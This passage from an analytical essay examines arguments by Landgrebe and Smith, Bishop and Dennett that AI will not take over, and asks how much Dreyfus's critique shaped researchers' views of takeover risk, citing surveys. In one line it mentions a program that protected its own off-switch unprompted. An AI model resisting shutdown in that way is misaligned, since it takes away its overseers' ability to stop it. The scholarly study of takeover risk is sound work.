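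### Landgrebe and Smith

The fullest recent argument from impossibility to safety is *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), a book by Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith. They hold that machines cannot match human intelligence for mathematical reasons. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, reconstructs two arguments from their work. The first is about coping, which he takes to be the same ability that Dreyfus had in mind when he wrote about know-how:

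1. There are complex systems that nobody can model on a computer well enough to rely on the predictions.
2. People cope in a world full of such systems.
3. If brains were computers, people could cope only by modelling some of these systems that well.
4. So brains are not computers.

The weather is an example of the systems in premise 1. If a small error in a forecast doubles every day, it grows about a thousandfold in ten days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would therefore extend the forecast by only ten days.

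Jonathan Simon grants premise 1 for the sake of argument and objects that the word "cope" is ambiguous. If it means doing as well as someone who had reliable models of these systems, premise 2 is false, because people don't do that well. Storms and financial crashes still surprise them. If it means something less demanding, premise 3 is false, because a computer can also get by with rough models. A farmer who cannot predict next month's rain can store water, and so can a program that controls a reservoir.

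Landgrebe and Smith's second argument is that the brain is one of these systems, so nobody can model it well enough to emulate it on a computer, and therefore it is not a computer. Jonathan Simon finds this argument ambiguous too. An emulation might have to match one particular brain moment by moment, or only work like a brain of that kind. Failing at the first would not show that brains are not computers, and the unpredictability of brains does not prevent the second. Similarly, a weather program can simulate realistic storms even though it cannot predict which storms will form next month.

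Neither argument establishes the claim in the book's title, either. Both conclude that brains are not computers, but concluding that computers can't do what brains do takes a further premise. Planes fly without flapping their wings, and AlphaZero beats every human chess player without playing the way people do. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that no other method could make a machine capable enough to be dangerous.

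### Bishop on artificial stupidity

In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI could redesign itself ever faster and supersede humanity. The computer scientist Mark Bishop, in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, replied that Hawking was both wrong and right. He began with the history of failed promises and cited Dreyfus for the first-step fallacy. He then gave three arguments, none of which comes from Dreyfus, that a computer will never have everything a human mind has:

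- Consciousness: if running a program could make a machine conscious, then a cup of tea would be conscious too, because one can match the changing physical states of almost any object to the program's steps.
- Understanding: John Searle, an American philosopher, imagined himself answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. He would give the right answers without understanding a word, and Bishop thinks the same is true of any computer.
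- Insight: the physicist Roger Penrose argued that mathematicians can see the truth of certain statements that no fixed system of rules can prove.

The first two arguments are about what goes on inside a machine. Even if both are sound, a machine could still plan better than anyone. Searle's example suggests this, since the answers in it are perfect. The third argument is about performance, and it is hard to reconcile with the proofs that AI has produced since.

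Bishop infers that a person working with an AI will always be more powerful than the AI alone, but this is doubtful. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave difficult cases to 50 doctors, half of whom could consult GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, but GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Even if Bishop were right, the combination would protect people only if they kept control of the AI.

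He also asks why a robot that cannot form its own goals would try to subjugate humanity unless an engineer had programmed it to. The factory program is one answer, because it protected its switch even though nobody had told it to.

Bishop was still worried about AI, though. He saw an "existential threat" in what he called artificial stupidity, and he belonged to a committee that campaigned for control of robot weapons. One of his examples, from a Human Rights Watch report, is a frightened mother who runs towards her children to stop them playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier would probably understand, but an autonomous weapon might detect two armed people and a third one charging. This is Dreyfus's relevance problem, and here the machine's lack of understanding is what makes it dangerous.

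Bishop also describes two programs that sold books on Amazon. In 2011 they raised the price of a book about flies to $23,698,655.93. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out that one program kept setting its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27 per cent, enough to take a $100 book past $23 million in 52 rounds. Bishop feared that armed robots on a border, such as the one between North and South Korea, might escalate in the same way. Such an accident could be catastrophic, but it would not be a takeover, because no machine would end up in control.

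### Dennett's different reason for calm

Daniel Dennett, who had worked on the robot Cog, accepted that the singularity, in which machines surpass human intelligence, might be possible in principle. In Edge's *The Singularity*, a short essay of 2015, he compared it to an urban legend, with some scientific plausibility and a punch line that makes people shudder. He complained that it distracted people from the more immediate problem that they were handing control to machines that cannot think.

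Dennett saw a danger in clueless machines "being ceded authority far beyond their competence". Each step in that direction makes sense when people take it. A calculator is better at sums than a person with a pencil, and a navigation system keeps better track of where you are. If a program diagnoses illness more reliably than any doctor, a doctor who overrules it risks a lawsuit. Dennett saw nothing wrong with relying on such machines as long as people remember what the machines cannot do and keep up their own skills, but he doubted that they would do either.

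Some evidence supports the second worry. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish clinics where experienced doctors had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, the share of examinations in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28 per cent before its introduction to 22 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

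Dennett's worry resembles Dreyfus's worry about subintelligent human beings, though Dennett was concerned with lost skills and misplaced trust, and Dreyfus with how people see themselves. Dennett's worry also weakens the case for being calm about takeover, because a system does not have to seize authority that people have already given it, and people may find that authority hard to take back once they have forgotten how to do the work.

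### How much influence the critique had

Most AI researchers of the time rejected Dreyfus, so he can hardly be the main reason many of them were unworried. Papert wrote in 1968 that "technical nonsense" pervaded every paragraph of Dreyfus's papers on AI. In the same memo, he also expressed sympathy for people who feared that technology threatened society and its values. McCarthy reached a reassuring conclusion without Dreyfus's premise. He thought in 1972 that programs could probably become more intelligent than people in every way, but that people were unlikely to hand over decisions to computers with startling results.

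AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes a poll from the same year that supports the same conclusion. The poll covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual takeover by intelligent machines, about half called it "negligible" and most of the others "substantial". Most participants also expected intelligent machines to improve human intellectual life, whereas Dreyfus feared they would let it wither. The poll did not record participants' reasons.

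In June 1972 ten men from AI research and related industries met at a villa on Lake Como to discuss threats to humanity from machine intelligence. They put off acting on the grounds that it was too early. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a 2023 historical study, attributes the delay to threats to the men's funding and to their political views about the future.

Direct evidence of Dreyfus's influence comes mostly from philosophers and academics on the edge of the field. Bishop cites Dreyfus while rejecting the singularity, although he relies more on other arguments. Chalmers thought Dreyfus important enough to answer. In the memorial article *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"*, White (2019) revisits Dreyfus's early projections to ask whether current fears about AI are warranted. None of them reports having stopped worrying about a takeover because of Dreyfus.

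Some readers admired Dreyfus but still worried about the dangers of AI. In *AI prediction case study 2*, Armstrong and colleagues called his 1965 predictions "astoundingly prescient". Armstrong worked under Bostrom, the director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied the risk of human extinction from AI.

Müller and Bostrom's survey allows a rough comparison. One of the four groups they surveyed had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy of AI, where Dreyfus was a keynote speaker and many participants doubted claims of easy progress.

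| Group | Even chance of machines that can do most jobs | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on general AI | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI researchers | 2050 | 50% | 8% |

The first two columns of figures are medians and the last is an average. Dreyfus's audience expected capable machines at about the same time as the most-cited researchers, and thought a catastrophe more than twice as likely. Across the whole survey, people who considered bodies important for AI did not expect capable machines any later than other respondents did. The comparison is crude, since fewer than half of the conference's participants replied and Dreyfus himself refused. Müller and Bostrom urged a random sample of non-respondents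 to reply, but only three more people did, too few to show whether sceptics had been less likely to take part.

Dreyfus may have had a broader influence that no survey would detect. His books helped to publicise the field's broken promises, and people who remember those are less likely to take warnings seriously. At a 2006 Dartmouth conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41 per cent of respondents said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said it would take more than fifty years. Dreyfus may have helped to make such doubts respectable. But anyone who had worked in AI through the 1970s and 1980s had seen the promises fail, and could have developed the same doubts without reading him.
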